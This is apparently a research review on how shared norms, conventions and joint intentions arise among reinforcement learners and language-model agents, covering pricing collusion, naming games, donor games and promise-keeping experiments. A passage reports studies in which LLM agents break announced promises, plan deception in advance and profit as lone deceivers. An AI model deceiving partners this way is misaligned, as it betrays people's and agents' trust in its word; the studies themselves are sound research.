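Agents can also learn to punish without a built-in wish to punish. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had Q-learning algorithms set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. Each algorithm could see recent prices and tried to maximise its own firm's profit. The researchers didn't instruct the algorithms to cooperate, give them prior knowledge of the market or let them communicate.

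The algorithms consistently learned to charge well above the competitive price, though somewhat less than a monopolist would. If one firm cut its price, the other temporarily cut its own, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Substantial collusion remained when there were three or four firms.

The punishments matter because high prices alone don't prove collusion. Calvano and colleagues point to earlier simulations by Waltman and Kaymak, whose algorithms also kept prices up. In those simulations, prices were even higher when the algorithms had no memory of past actions and so couldn't punish anyone. These algorithms had probably just failed to learn to compete.

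*Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) found that the most successful pricing algorithms in its simplified market learned win-stay-lose-shift, one of the strategies that the Reciprocator competed against. The payoff table from the first section shows why this strategy can sustain cooperation between selfish players. A player who competes once against it earns 8 points instead of 7, but both players then compete for one round and earn 4 each before they return to cooperation. The player gains 1 point and then loses 3, so competing is worthwhile only if the player cares very little about the next round. When people played against the algorithms, outcomes varied greatly because people used many different strategies.

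The pricing algorithms respond to prices, whether or not a rival has done anything wrong. *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, by Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, tested a market in which a low price could result from either a rival's deviation or weak demand. Both causes set off price wars, so firms sometimes suffered them even when neither had undercut the other.

The usual test in competition law is whether firms made an explicit agreement, which is close to what Gilbert calls a joint commitment. The algorithms keep prices high without such an agreement. But they typically take hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn to do this, and Calvano and colleagues leave open how fast such algorithms could learn in real markets.

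### Where planning as a group still makes a difference

Agents can thus form stable norms, including ones they enforce on each other, without planning jointly. The pricing algorithms are the clearest case because they had only their own profits to pursue and a memory of past prices. Vinitsky and colleagues, by contrast, gave their agents a motive to punish along with the group, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan built theirs to assume that rules are shared.

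Separate learners still have trouble finding the best joint solution. In Hi-Lo, a group-agent picks "high" before the first round. But a learner whose partners have chosen "low" 70% of the time has averaged 0.6 points from high and 0.7 from low, so it learns to choose low. If its partners learn the same way, they can all get stuck on low, as the berry planters did on blue.

Each of these learners also learns only its own part. The 2016 planner, by contrast, works out both players' moves, so it can take either role on a grid it has never seen. Matiisen and colleagues' third agent had learned to reach its own landmark but could rarely go to a different one when that was the one free. HOP comes closer to the planner because it can change its target when it sees what the others are doing. But it looks for the best reply to its partners' goals rather than the combination of goals that would be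 best for all of them.

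## Conventions and cooperation among language model agents

Unlike the learners in the last section, which start from nothing, language models have already learned from human writing, including many descriptions of people who cooperate, keep promises and punish cheats. Researchers can describe a game to several copies of a model in ordinary words and see what the group settles on. The models' networks stay fixed during play, so the agents learn only from the text in their prompts, such as a record of earlier moves.

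### Agreeing on a name

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of a model play a naming game. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw a record of its last five games. If a fraction p of the others use a letter, choosing it earns 150p − 50 points on average. This average is −35 when all ten letters are equally common, and positive only when more than a third of the others use the chosen letter.

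Populations of all four models converged on a single letter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two of the three Llama models did so within 15 population rounds, where an agent plays once or twice per round on average. Populations of 200 agents and populations that chose from 26 letters also converged.

The prompt described a 100-round partnership between two players and told each to maximise its own points. It never mentioned a convention for the group, so no agent could have been trying to create one. The population's convention was a by-product of agents trying to match one partner at a time, as it was among the simple reinforcement learners.

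The agents mostly followed a rule much like win-stay-lose-shift. When there were only two letters, Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent whose first game was a success repeated its letter more than 99% of the time. After a failure, it switched to its partner's letter about 97% of the time. A bias towards M appeared only in the third game:

| What the agent remembers | Chance that it plays M next |
|---|---|
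| Nothing | 51% |
| Played Q, partner played M | 95% |
| Played M, partner played Q | 0.5% |
| Played M against Q, then Q against M | 85% |
| Played Q against M, then M against Q | 55% |

If the model treated the two letters alike, the last two figures would add up to 100%. When two agents with these opposite histories meet, they both choose M 47% of the time and both choose Q only 7% of the time. The bias helps break a tie that the 2016 group-agent could not break, but it also makes some conventions much more likely than others, which Flint Ashery and colleagues call a collective bias. In the game with ten letters, the collective bias appeared even among Claude agents, which had shown no significant preference in their first game.

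The researchers also tested how large a minority had to be to overturn a convention. They added agents that always used the other letter. In similar experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% was enough. Among the language models, the share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the population already used. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter even without these added agents.

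### When size settles the outcome

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied much larger populations. They used simulations because running thousands of language models would have been too expensive. An agent that chooses between two words and remembers five games has only 1,365 possible memories. The researchers extracted each model's probability of choosing either word for every memory and used those probabilities in the simulations.

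In experiments with pairs of words such as "her" and "his", interaction could strengthen a model's initial preference, create one where there was none, or reverse it. For example, a single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more usually settled on "gay". Single agents of all four models had nearly the same tendencies when choosing between "her" and "his", but in populations, two of the models settled on "her" and the other two on "his".

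As the population grew, the favoured word won more often, until it won every time. For one pair of words, GPT-4o populations chose the favoured word in 63% of runs at the smallest size and in 100% at the largest. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A few large Llama populations never agreed.

Chance matters less in a larger group, so large groups follow their agents' average tendency. Suppose each agent independently picks M with probability 0.563, the average for Llama 3.1 agents in their third game. Q would have a majority in about a quarter of groups of 25, but in fewer than one in 10,000 groups of 1,000. A small group can therefore settle on Q because of an early chance majority.

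Flint and colleagues found that the losing word is sometimes stable too, meaning that a population already using it would keep it, but large populations that start without a convention never settle on it. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) suggests that opinions can become locked in similarly. In groups of 20 to 500 agents, including copies of GPT-5 mini, the majority's influence stayed about the same or grew with group size, while the models' own leanings tended to weaken. A large group may therefore keep an opinion that its members would not have chosen alone.

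### Ten generations of donors

Players in the naming game have no reason to disagree, since matching is best for both. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tested whether agents also learn to make sacrifices for one another. Twelve copies of a model each start with 10 units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds, half of them are donors. A donor can give any amount to a recipient, who gets twice that amount. If every donor gave everything, the average agent would finish with 30,720 units.

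No two agents meet twice, so giving can benefit a donor only through its reputation. Before deciding, the donor learns what share of resources the recipient gave away in the previous round, what share that recipient's partner had given the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. After the last round, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and write their own, each a single sentence long. The cycle runs for ten generations.

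Cooperation increased among copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined among copies of GPT-4o. It increased slightly among copies of Gemini 1.5 Flash but collapsed in several runs. One first-generation Claude agent planned to open by giving 40%, and one in the tenth generation planned to open with 62% and had detailed rules for responding to stingy partners. Between the corresponding GPT-4o agents, the planned opening fell from 20% to 6%.

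Three of the five Claude runs succeeded. In those runs, first-generation agents gave away 50%, 53% and 54% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society cannot recover if its initial generosity falls below some threshold, though five runs are too few to locate any such threshold.

Cooperation could have risen because a norm rewarded generosity or because the model tends to write generous strategies, and there is some evidence for both. In the best Claude run, selection favoured more generous agents in six generations, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run. Claude's cooperation also rose less when donors could see only one round back instead of three, which suggests that reputation mattered. But new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous.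 Vallinder and Hughes propose separating the two explanations by placing new agents in the same fixed population and comparing their strategies.

In another version, a donor could punish a recipient by spending units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude agents did this in only 0.06% of encounters and ended up somewhat richer than without the option. Gemini agents did it in 14% and became much poorer. The option alone may have deterred free riding among the Claude agents, but the evidence is weak because they punished so rarely and results varied so much between runs.

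### Punishing the punishers

A rule backed by punishment is vulnerable because whoever punishes loses something by it, so everyone would rather leave punishing to others. The political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed that a metanorm, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish, could solve this problem. Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024), in *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, looked for metanorms among seven copies of GPT-4. Each agent either took a test and earned about 50 points or cheated and earned about 30 more. The agents then saw all the scores, which revealed who had cheated, and took turns discussing them. During the discussion, an agent could give up 20 points to take 90 from another. Cheating therefore raised an agent's expected score if it expected to be punished less than once for every three times it cheated.

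Horiguchi and colleagues set each agent's boldness and vengefulness in its prompt. Agents punished most when both traits were high. They report that agents developed a metanorm of punishing those who do not punish cheating, but in the cases they describe in detail, the agents enforced a rule close to the opposite, which protected cheating. In two of ten runs, nearly everyone cheated, and the agents punished those who had punished cheating, because they considered such punishment disruptive. In two other runs, cheats retaliated on behalf of a fellow cheat.

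In a further experiment, the researchers gave agents short personality descriptions and let the successful ones spread over 40 generations. One of the five trials ended with many cheats, while in two others they quickly disappeared. The groups started with different personalities, so these outcomes may reflect the starting mix as well as what happened during play.

### A definition that ignores what agents think

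Do any of these groups have norms? They would not if norms required the kind of shared intentionality that Tomasello describes in people. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, argue that such a requirement makes researchers look only for norms that arise as human norms do. Machines may sustain norms by other means, just as animals may. Their definition, adapted from work on animals, therefore leaves out what goes on inside the agents. A group has a norm if three things are true:

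1. The members behave in a regular way.
2. The members maintain the regularity socially. They can affect one another, they act as if something is at stake for them, and they can improve or worsen that stake for each other.
3. Similar groups in similar conditions could settle on a different regularity.

The second condition excludes animals that all drink at the only water source in a dry landscape. The third excludes races such as the one between high-frequency trading firms, which spent heavily to cut the round-trip time between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13 and then to 8.5. Each firm sped up because of its rivals, so the pressure was social, but every such market moves towards the highest possible speed. Anagnou and Salge call this social scaffolding.

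Each condition can be tested. For the first, researchers check whether behaviour becomes more uniform over time. For the second, they remove the agents' power to affect one another's stakes and see whether the regularity disappears. If it persists, it may still be a norm that the same group once maintained and its members have since internalised. For the third, they run the system many times and see whether the agents settle on different behaviours.

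Anagnou and Salge apply these tests to the naming game and conclude that the ten-letter version produces a norm, though only weakly, because some letters are much more likely to win than others. They infer social maintenance from the game's rules, which make each agent's score depend on its partner's choice. Actually running the second test would mean, for example, giving agents the same score whether or not they matched. The table adds two variants from the experiments above.

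| Test | Ten letters, 24 agents | Whole alphabet | Two words, population above the critical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does behaviour converge? | Yes | Yes, on A | Yes, in nearly all cases |
| Do agents maintain it? | Yes, judging by the rules | Doubtful, since single agents choose A anyway | Yes, judging by the rules |
| Could it have settled elsewhere? | Yes | No | No |
| Result | Norm | Not a norm | Social scaffolding |

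The last column oddly implies that twenty agents that use a word to match their partners can have a norm, while 10,000 agents that use the same word for the same reason do not. In his account of conventions, Lewis instead asks whether people would have followed an alternative if the others had, and some of the losing words pass that test. Anagnou and Salge ask whether a group would ever arrive at the alternative from a similar start. Their question is more useful for predicting what a new group will do, but it is less clear that it captures what makes something a norm.

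The definition is also broader than the one this report started with, because it doesn't require members to expect anything of each other. Anagnou and Salge note that Calvano and colleagues' algorithms set prices that varied across 1,000 identical runs. Since the algorithms also punished price cuts, their high prices appear to qualify as a norm. A group could pass all three tests without any member thinking that anyone *ought* to comply. Anagnou and Salge accept this, and ask what produces a norm only after using the tests to identify one.

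### Stakes from the prompt and stakes from training

The prompt in the naming game offers agents 100 points for a match, and the one in the donor game instructs them to maximise the units they hold at the end. Anagnou and Salge call these context-level stakes. They exist only while the prompt is in the model's context. These stakes make the results less surprising, since theorists already knew that such payoffs produce conventions. The experiments show that language models can sustain a norm when someone gives them a reason to, but not which norms they would form by themselves.

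Models also act as if certain things matter even when no prompt has mentioned them. Anagnou and Salge call these emulated stakes and trace them to training. In an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, a model often abandoned its correct answer to a question after reading that several other participants had all given the same wrong answer, even though the instructions gave it no reason to agree. Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, reduced this conformity, so the tendency probably came from the human writing used in the first stage of training.

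This conformity is not a norm under the definition, because the other participants were only lines of text that could not react. The model has inherited a habit that people once enforced among themselves, but without the community that enforced it. Anagnou and Salge call this an emulated regularity. A later experiment by Bito and colleagues suggests that the conformity is partly social. Models conformed more when their votes were public, or when the others were colleagues they would keep working with, and five of the six models tested showed this kind of conformity. If such agents worked together and could reward or snub each other, the inherited habit might become a norm of their own.

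The generous strategies of new Claude agents in the donor game may have a similar origin. All the models had the same instructions, so the payoffs cannot explain why one model revised its elders' advice upwards and another downwards. Researchers could investigate this by comparing versions of a model before and after the later stages of training, or by varying how much is at stake. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) varies the stakes in a game where agents must make individual sacrifices to avoid a collective loss. If agents contribute about the same whatever the risk, the paper classifies their cooperation as a default.

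Inherited stakes matter most outside the laboratory. Anagnou and Salge imagine a purchasing agent that a company has told to get a good deal, and whose training also inclines it to help the supplier's agent. Nobody has assigned points to either aim, so there is no payoff table from which to predict what norms a market of such agents would develop.

### From choosing a word to doing a job

In these experiments, the agents have almost nothing to learn about low-level actions. In the naming game, a move is one letter, and every agent wants to match the others, so none has to choose whether to cooperate. Donors do have a strategic choice, but they carry it out by writing a number. In the norms game, agents cheat and punish by issuing commands. Unlike players on the 2016 grids, none of these agents has to find a route or time its steps.

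More recent studies give agents some work to do. In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 18 agents divide their labour between three products for 30 rounds, though this labour consisted only of choosing three percentages. The agents' roles soon became almost completely fixed, although no one assigned them. Agents also stayed with close partners after bad rounds, whereas weaker ties broke. But the researchers had built in modules for emotion, moral judgement and social identity, and had placed 12 of the agents in two families. Much of the "we" was therefore there from the start, as it was with the group-agent in the 2016 planner.

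*The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) studied agents that could move around. Some models consistently made moves that served themselves, while others made moves that served the group, regardless of how the prompt was worded. This suggests that training gave the models a stake in the outcome, though the agents still chose among a small set of moves.

Cooperation can fail at a step as simple as saving a result where a partner can find it. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents depended on each other's intermediate results, but nobody told them that other agents existed. Their instructions described a memory store as being for their own convenience. Any result an agent saved there was also available to its partner. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 nano agents always saved their results, Claude Sonnet 5 agents did in 9 of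 50 trials, and Gemini 3.7 Flash agents never did in 100. All four models used a partner's result when they found one. An ordinary workflow instruction also made a large difference. Without it, three quarters of GPT-6 Astra agents that found the store empty never saved a result.

The successful pairs worked together although neither agent knew it had a partner, so neither could have had a joint intention. Whether a pair succeeded depended on a habit of taking notes.

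Knowing about the partner and wanting the same outcome doesn't guarantee success. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents instructed to maximise the group's revenue needed information that others held and could send without any loss to themselves. Some models reached about 80% of the best possible result, while others stayed below 20%, partly because agents withheld information or sent it late. More capable models were not reliably more cooperative. Sending information didn't raise the sender's own payoff, so agents that pursued only their own tasks had no reason to do it, whereas a group-agent would have sent it at once.

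Agents also have trouble working out what a partner is trying to do. *CollabSim* (2026) measured how closely partners agreed in their accounts of the state of the task, each other's intentions and their own plans. In three of four tasks, they agreed most about the state of the task and least about intentions. The gap was negligible in a trading game in which both players could see all the available moves, and wider when each partner had private information. In the remaining task, one agent gave directions for a drawing and the other turned them into strokes. Those partners agreed slightly more about intentions (0.79) than about plans (0.76), so understanding what a partner wanted did not always settle how to do it. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026) also found agents unreliable at joint decisions when each saw only part of the situation, partly because they shared too little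 information and made mathematical mistakes.

### Does talk of "we" predict what agents do?

When a language model agent writes "we," the word could be a sign of a joint intention or just a common way to write a friendly message. Researchers do not seem to have tested whether the word itself predicts an agent's next move, but several have compared agents' cooperative messages with their actions.

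*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) reports on a 30-round prisoner's dilemma in which copies of a small model, Gemma 3 12B, exchanged messages after each round. One in ten moves flipped by accident. Some agents were neutrally instructed to maximise their payoff, others to be benevolent, and others to deceive. In one game, a neutral agent wrote, "I believe we both benefit when we cooperate," and cooperation largely held afterwards.

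The researchers calculated how much a message reveals about the sender's next move, where 1 bit would reveal it completely. Messages from benevolent and neutral agents carried 0.50 and 0.49 bits, and messages from deceptive agents carried 0.02. Deceptive agents promised cooperation in 89% of the rounds in which they defected and in 75% of those in which they cooperated, so they were slightly more likely to defect after a promise than without one. Friendly messages predicted cooperation only when the agent had no instruction to deceive, which a partner could not know in advance.

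Honest messages helped agents restore cooperation. After both players had defected, neutral agents returned to cooperation 22% of the time if they could talk and 9% if they could not. But in a four-player game about maintaining a shared resource, a lone deceiver among three benevolent agents earned more with messages (7.1 points per round) than without (3.8).

Models also break promises when no one has told them to deceive. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine frontier models in one-shot games and found that agents departed from their public announcements in about 57% of scenarios. Most of the models usually did so without mentioning that they were breaking a promise. The same lead author's study of repeated games, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), recorded each agent's private plan before its announcement. Where deception was most common,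 more than 90% of the breaches were planned before the announcement. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and almost never keep its word in another. Models that did not treat announcements as binding had an advantage from the first round over those that did.

Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, compared what newer models do after apologising. The researchers told two copies of a model how an earlier round of a prisoner's dilemma had gone. Each copy could apologise and give a reason, and both then chose their next moves. After exploiting its partner, Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated in 73% of trials where it apologised and 41% of those where it did not. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always apologised after exploiting their partners and then cooperated at least 96% of the time, but GPT-5.5's partner cooperated only 66% of the time and Gemini's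 only 46%.

Mistral Large 3 talked about repairing trust but did not do it. In all 30 trials where one copy had exploited the other and neither had any earlier history to go on, both apologised and then both defected. When Mistral had been the one to defect and gave "repair trust" as its reason, the next round ended in mutual defection about half the time and in mutual cooperation less than a quarter of the time. For Claude, the same stated reason led to mutual cooperation about three quarters of the time. Anagnou and Salge therefore recommend looking for norms only in what agents do. If harsher sanctions produce better apologies but the same behaviour, they have not affected anything the agents act as if they care about.

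An appeal to the group can even reduce cooperation. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) told models that their partner in a public goods game was a copy of themselves. This led most of the models to contribute less when the prompt had asked them to pursue the collective good, and more when it had asked them to be selfish. The tone of the models' reasoning roughly tracked how much they gave.

Keeping a promise also involves knowing who can cancel it, a question central to Gilbert's joint commitments. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested simpler promises that an agent makes to one person in a group chat. Smaller models kept promises even after that person had released them. Larger models, and those that reason at length before answering, dropped promises when anyone in the chat directly told them to. Nearly all the models then resumed a promise when a bystander told them to. They treated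 the promise as an instruction that the latest speaker could change, not as something owed to a particular person. An explicit rule about who could release them corrected this deference.

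## What the models explain about joint intention and what they leave out

Most of the agents described so far cannot make promises, yet many of them coordinate well. The table compares the main cases.

| Model or experiment | Strategy learned? | Execution learned? | Group-agent? | Sanctions? | Tested against people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-mode planner (Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues) | Infers the partner's mode and picks its own | Plans routes, learns habits | Built in | Only competing in return | Yes |
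| Feature norms (Ho and colleagues) | No, interests coincide | Plans routes, learns features | Built in | No | Yes |
| Fair division (Yu and Thompson) | No, it weighs whole plans | No, one choice a day | Built in | No | Yes |
| Tacit agreement (Le Pargneux and colleagues) | Learns which joint rule the partner follows | No, one button | No, but the possible joint rules are built in | No | Yes |
| Boobytrap game (Misyak and Chater) | No, it computes a bargain | No, one choice | No | Yes, traps | Yes |
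| Norm-adaptive agents (Stastny and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, in the coin game | A principle for the pair is built in | Yes | No |
| Imagined We (Tang and colleagues) | No, only the target | Yes, beforehand with one stag | Built in | No | Yes |
| Bayesian Reciprocator (Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues) | Learns whom to help | No, options are payoffs | No | Withholds help | No |
| Gatherers and wolves (Leibo and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
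| HOP (Huang and colleagues) | Infers goals and plans a reply | Yes | No | No | No |
| Rule learners (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan) | Learns which rules apply | Plans routes | No, but shared rules are assumed | No | No |
| Sanction learners (Vinitsky and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Pricing algorithms (Calvano and colleagues) | Yes | No, one price | No | Yes, price cuts | No |
| Naming game (Flint Ashery and colleagues) | Learns a letter | No, one letter | No | No | Only against earlier experiments |

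A designer supplied every group-agent in the table. The gatherers, wolves and sanction learners learned both strategy and execution, and they have no group-agent. The table also shows a gap in the evidence about enforcement. Apart from competing in return, only the boobytrap game combines sanctions with human players, and those players set their traps before they know what their partner has done, so they can use a trap to deter a betrayal but not to respond to one.

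### What the models explain

Chater and colleagues observe that philosophers mostly analyse what it means to share a plan, and often sidestep how people choose one by assuming that somebody has said "let's move the table". The models help explain this choice. Two agents that know the same facts and work out which plan is best for both can reach the same answer without communicating, as long as a single plan is best. If several plans are equally good, the agents can use the moves they both see as evidence of which plan is under way.

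Each agent takes its own part from one plan for everyone, so their plans mesh and they can recover from a collision. On a new grid, agents can still use what they have learned about whose costs count for less, but not a count of moves on particular squares.

Some of this coordination doesn't require agents to think as a "we". HOP adjusts to its partners by predicting what they will do, and players in the second courtyard may have brought a personal habit with them. A group-agent makes the clearest difference in games like Hi-Lo, before partners have any useful history of playing together.

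### What they take for granted

Agents with a group-agent also share a model of the task and usually know each other's goals. Everyday interactions are often less clear. In an example from Chater and colleagues, an author hands someone a copy of their new book. The recipient should thank the author and keep the book if it is a gift, but admire it and give it back if the author is only showing it. The author makes the same movement in both cases, so the two people have to agree on which interaction they are in. On the grids, players learn which interaction they are in from the instructions before play starts.

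Stating the goal doesn't fully solve the problem. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) notes that people and AI agents may interpret an explicit goal in incompatible ways, and that the statement can go out of date as the work changes.

Partners may also need common knowledge, which requires more than each of them knowing the same thing. Suppose a writer is about to hand someone a copy of a book and overhears a friend whisper to the recipient that the writer is giving everyone a copy. Both now know that the book is a gift. But if the writer casually passes it over and the recipient immediately exclaims at such generosity, the writer will still be taken aback, because they had not yet openly acknowledged the gift. Such cases don't arise in most of the models, because every agent sees everything.

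Chater and colleagues argue that people have to start by presuming a large body of common ground, because they cannot build it up from private knowledge. For each piece, they would have to check what the other person knows about what they know, and so on without end.

Such presumptions can be wrong. Students at a party may each dislike heavy drinking but believe everyone else approves of it. If each works out what "we" would agree to, they will all drink heavily. A group-agent that reads the players' true goals off the screen can't make this mistake, so these models can't explain norms that survive because people misjudge each other's wishes. The berry planters settled on a colour that none of them preferred, but punishment kept them there, not false beliefs about each other's tastes.

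### Is the "we" put in by hand?

A model that starts with a group-agent assumes much of what it would need to explain about where joint intentions come from. Its designers have also decided who belongs to the group and what the group wants.

Chater and colleagues imagine a rich gangster and a poor, frightened sidekick with a stolen watch. When the gangster hands it over, the sidekick looks at it and gives it back, but when the sidekick hands it over, the gangster keeps it. Suppose the watch is worth 2 to the gangster and 10 to the sidekick. A group-agent that weighted them equally would leave the watch with the sidekick. If the gangster's weight is w and the sidekick's is 1 − w, the group-agent would give the watch to the gangster only if 2w > 10(1 − w), or w above 0.83. The 2016 planner could learn such a weight over many rounds, but the sidekick understands the situation from the start.

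Membership isn't always voluntary either. In a Yorkshire fishing village, people could reserve a pile of driftwood by putting two stones on it. Other villagers could not take the wood just by saying they had never joined the arrangement.

The main reply to the objection is that individual reasoning doesn't work without some kind of "we", because players who try to predict each other face a regress. Chater and colleagues argue that cutting the regress short, as level-K planning does, doesn't help with coordination. Suppose both players reason two levels deep, so that Blue tries to do whatever Yellow expects Blue to do. Working out what Yellow expects is at least as hard as deciding what to do. A rule of thumb could supply the answer, but then the rule would explain the coordination, and both players could have used it without reasoning about each other's expectations.

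A theorist can instead look for equilibria, but many games have several. If both people treat the book as a gift, their readings are consistent, and the same is true if both treat it as a loan for inspection. The two people can't work out which reading to adopt just from a list of the consistent ones.

This reply shows that mutual prediction is not enough, but not that agents need a group-agent. The naming-game populations and the pricing algorithms both avoided the regress by responding to past results. Chater and colleagues themselves accept that people can take the rules of the road from their culture instead of working them out. Group reasoning also cannot choose between equally good equilibria, such as clockwise and anticlockwise.

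The objection is therefore right that a need for joint reasoning doesn't explain how an agent acquires it. But the models can show what follows once agents have it, which was the stated aim of most of the papers. To study how agents acquire joint reasoning, researchers could train agents without a group-agent on many tasks and with many partners, then test whether their networks had learned to represent a plan for both players. Predicting the partner's next position, as Matiisen and colleagues' agents did, would not be enough to show such a plan, since a selfish player also benefits from these predictions.

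### Obligation, rebuke and release

The table has no column for what partners owe each other because it would be almost empty. In *Shared intention and personal intentions*, Gilbert turns the features of joint commitment into three criteria for any account of shared intention. The criteria are that people can share an intention that none of them personally has (*disjunction*), that nobody can change the shared intention or withdraw from it on their own unless they have agreed otherwise (*concurrence*), and that each person owes it to the others to act on the intention (*obligation*).

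*Creature Construction and the Morality of Shared Agency* describes an owner named Dee who compares creatures built on Bratman's principles with creatures built on Gilbert's. A Gilbert-style creature understands that it has an obligation to its fellows, and that they are entitled to make demands of it and rebuke it if it fails. Dee expects the Gilbert-style creatures to be more reliable but worries that they will be unhappy, living in fear of each other's rebukes.

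A stochastic game could represent some of this if its state included a record of commitments. Each entry would list the partners, the task and whether the commitment is still open. Unlike the joint intention in the Imagined We, the entry would stay open even if every partner had privately lost interest, which would satisfy the disjunction criterion.

To represent *obligation*, an agent could lose points for abandoning a partner while the entry is open. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents already lose points for breaking rules, but the penalty does not depend on whom they have let down or whether that agent has excused them. Representing *release* requires a rule that an entry closes only when all the partners agree to close it.

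Suppose Blue and Yellow are hunting a stag worth 5 points to each. Blue notices an animal worth 10 that it can catch alone, which would leave Yellow with a hare worth 1. Blue could ask Yellow to release it and offer 4.5 of the 10 points in return, so that each ends up with 5.5 and both gain. But if the penalty for leaving is only 3, Blue does better by walking off, since 10 − 3 = 7. It will ask only if the penalty is above 4.5. A low penalty therefore lets Blue leave without asking, as long as it accepts the loss of points. Even a high penalty doesn't fully capture Gilbert's idea, because losing the points settles the matter, whereas Blue would still owe Yellow something after breaking a commitment.

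To represent *standing to rebuke*, a model would need a message that counts as a rebuke only if it comes from someone to whom the offender owed the action. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents learn what the group punishes, but any of them can zap any other. The language models that resumed a cancelled promise at a bystander's request made a similar mistake by treating the bystander as entitled to decide.

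Agents would also need ways to excuse themselves, even in exchanges much smaller than a promise. *How could we make a social robot?* describes someone at a crowded conference who catches a newly arrived colleague's eye, points to a name badge and gestures towards the registration desk. If the newcomer smiles back but stays put, the first colleague will think the message has failed. Holding up a conference pack would show that the newcomer has already registered. By responding at all, the newcomer has joined a small cooperative exchange and now has to explain not going to the desk.

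### Telling joint plans from habits

Watching people for a short time isn't enough to tell whether they share an intention. In *Shared Agency without Shared Intention*, Asarnow notes that for a while an observer could not tell two people taking a walk together from two strangers who keep the same pace and distance. Longer records can be ambiguous too, as in the first button-game experiment by Le Pargneux and colleagues.

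One test experimenters can run is *switching*, in which they change the task so that a different joint plan becomes better for both players. Suppose two players have settled on "high" in Hi-Lo, and the experimenters then openly swap the payoffs, so that matching on high earns 1 and matching on low earns 2. If Blue thinks Yellow will repeat high with probability 0.9, Blue expects to earn 0.9 from high and only 0.2 from low. A best-responder will therefore keep playing high, and will switch only if it thinks Yellow is less than two-thirds likely to repeat. A player who acts from habit will also keep playing high at first. Two players who ask what "we" should do will both switch on the next round.

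*Persistence among alternatives* tests whether partners keep to one goal when others are available. The hunts with extra stags provided this test, but the partners could have kept to one stag by following a simple rule, such as chasing the stag nearest the middle of the team. To check for this, experimenters could fence off that stag so that the rule fails.

*Transfer* is more informative if the partners also swap roles, because someone who has planned for both already knows the other role. Swapping roles still doesn't rule out a selfish player who has studied the partner closely, so the new task should also have an equilibrium that is worse for both partners, where such players could get stuck.

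How an agent responds when its partner stops doing its part comes closest to testing obligation. To rule out that the agent only wants the partner's help, experimenters could have the partner stop after the agent has received its reward but before the partner has. They could also vary whether the agent had released the partner. If the agent protests only when it has not released the partner, it is treating the action as something the partner owes.

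No single test is decisive, because a designer could write a special rule to pass any one of them. An agent that passed all four in unfamiliar tasks would be much harder to explain as a set of habits.

### When a group acts as one agent

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) uses this kind of intervention to define when it is accurate to describe several agents as one. The definition depends only on how the group responds to change, not on what its members think of each other.

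Jørgensen and colleagues first define a single agent as a decision-maker whose policy responds rationally to some utility function in every situation the model allows. Anything meets this definition if it is indifferent to every outcome, so they call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes between at least two situations.

For a group, they compare a detailed model containing all the members with a simpler one containing a single agent. One translation, τ, converts results in the detailed model into results in the simpler one. Another, ω, does the same for changes that an experimenter makes. The simpler model is valid if, for every change y that the translation covers,

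results of the detailed model after y, translated by τ = results of the simpler model after ω(y)

A group is a collective agent if a valid simpler model represents it as a single agent. The model must predict what the group does now and what it would do if its circumstances changed.

The leading example is the actor-critic method in reinforcement learning. The critic tries to predict how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action that the critic rates highest. Neither aims to maximise the reward itself. Suppose action 1 brings a reward 60% of the time and action 0 does so 30% of the time. An accurate critic rates them 0.6 and 0.3, so the actor chooses action 1. If an experimenter raises the chance for action 0 to 80%, the critic's rating of action 0 rises and the actor switches to it. The pair responds as a single reward-maximising agent would, so the simpler model,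 which treats them as one agent, is valid.

Another example has the same payoffs as Hi-Lo. If each agent chooses its best response, the pair can end up at "both high" or "both low", while a single agent controlling both choices would always pick "both high". Because the two models give different sets of results, the pair is not a collective agent under this description, even though its members share a reward. If each agent instead chooses as if it moved first and the other would adapt, both pick high, and the pair is a collective agent. Collective agency depends on how the members reason as well as on what they want. This reasoning would not solve the clockwise-or-anticlockwise problem, though, because each player could "move first" in a different direction.

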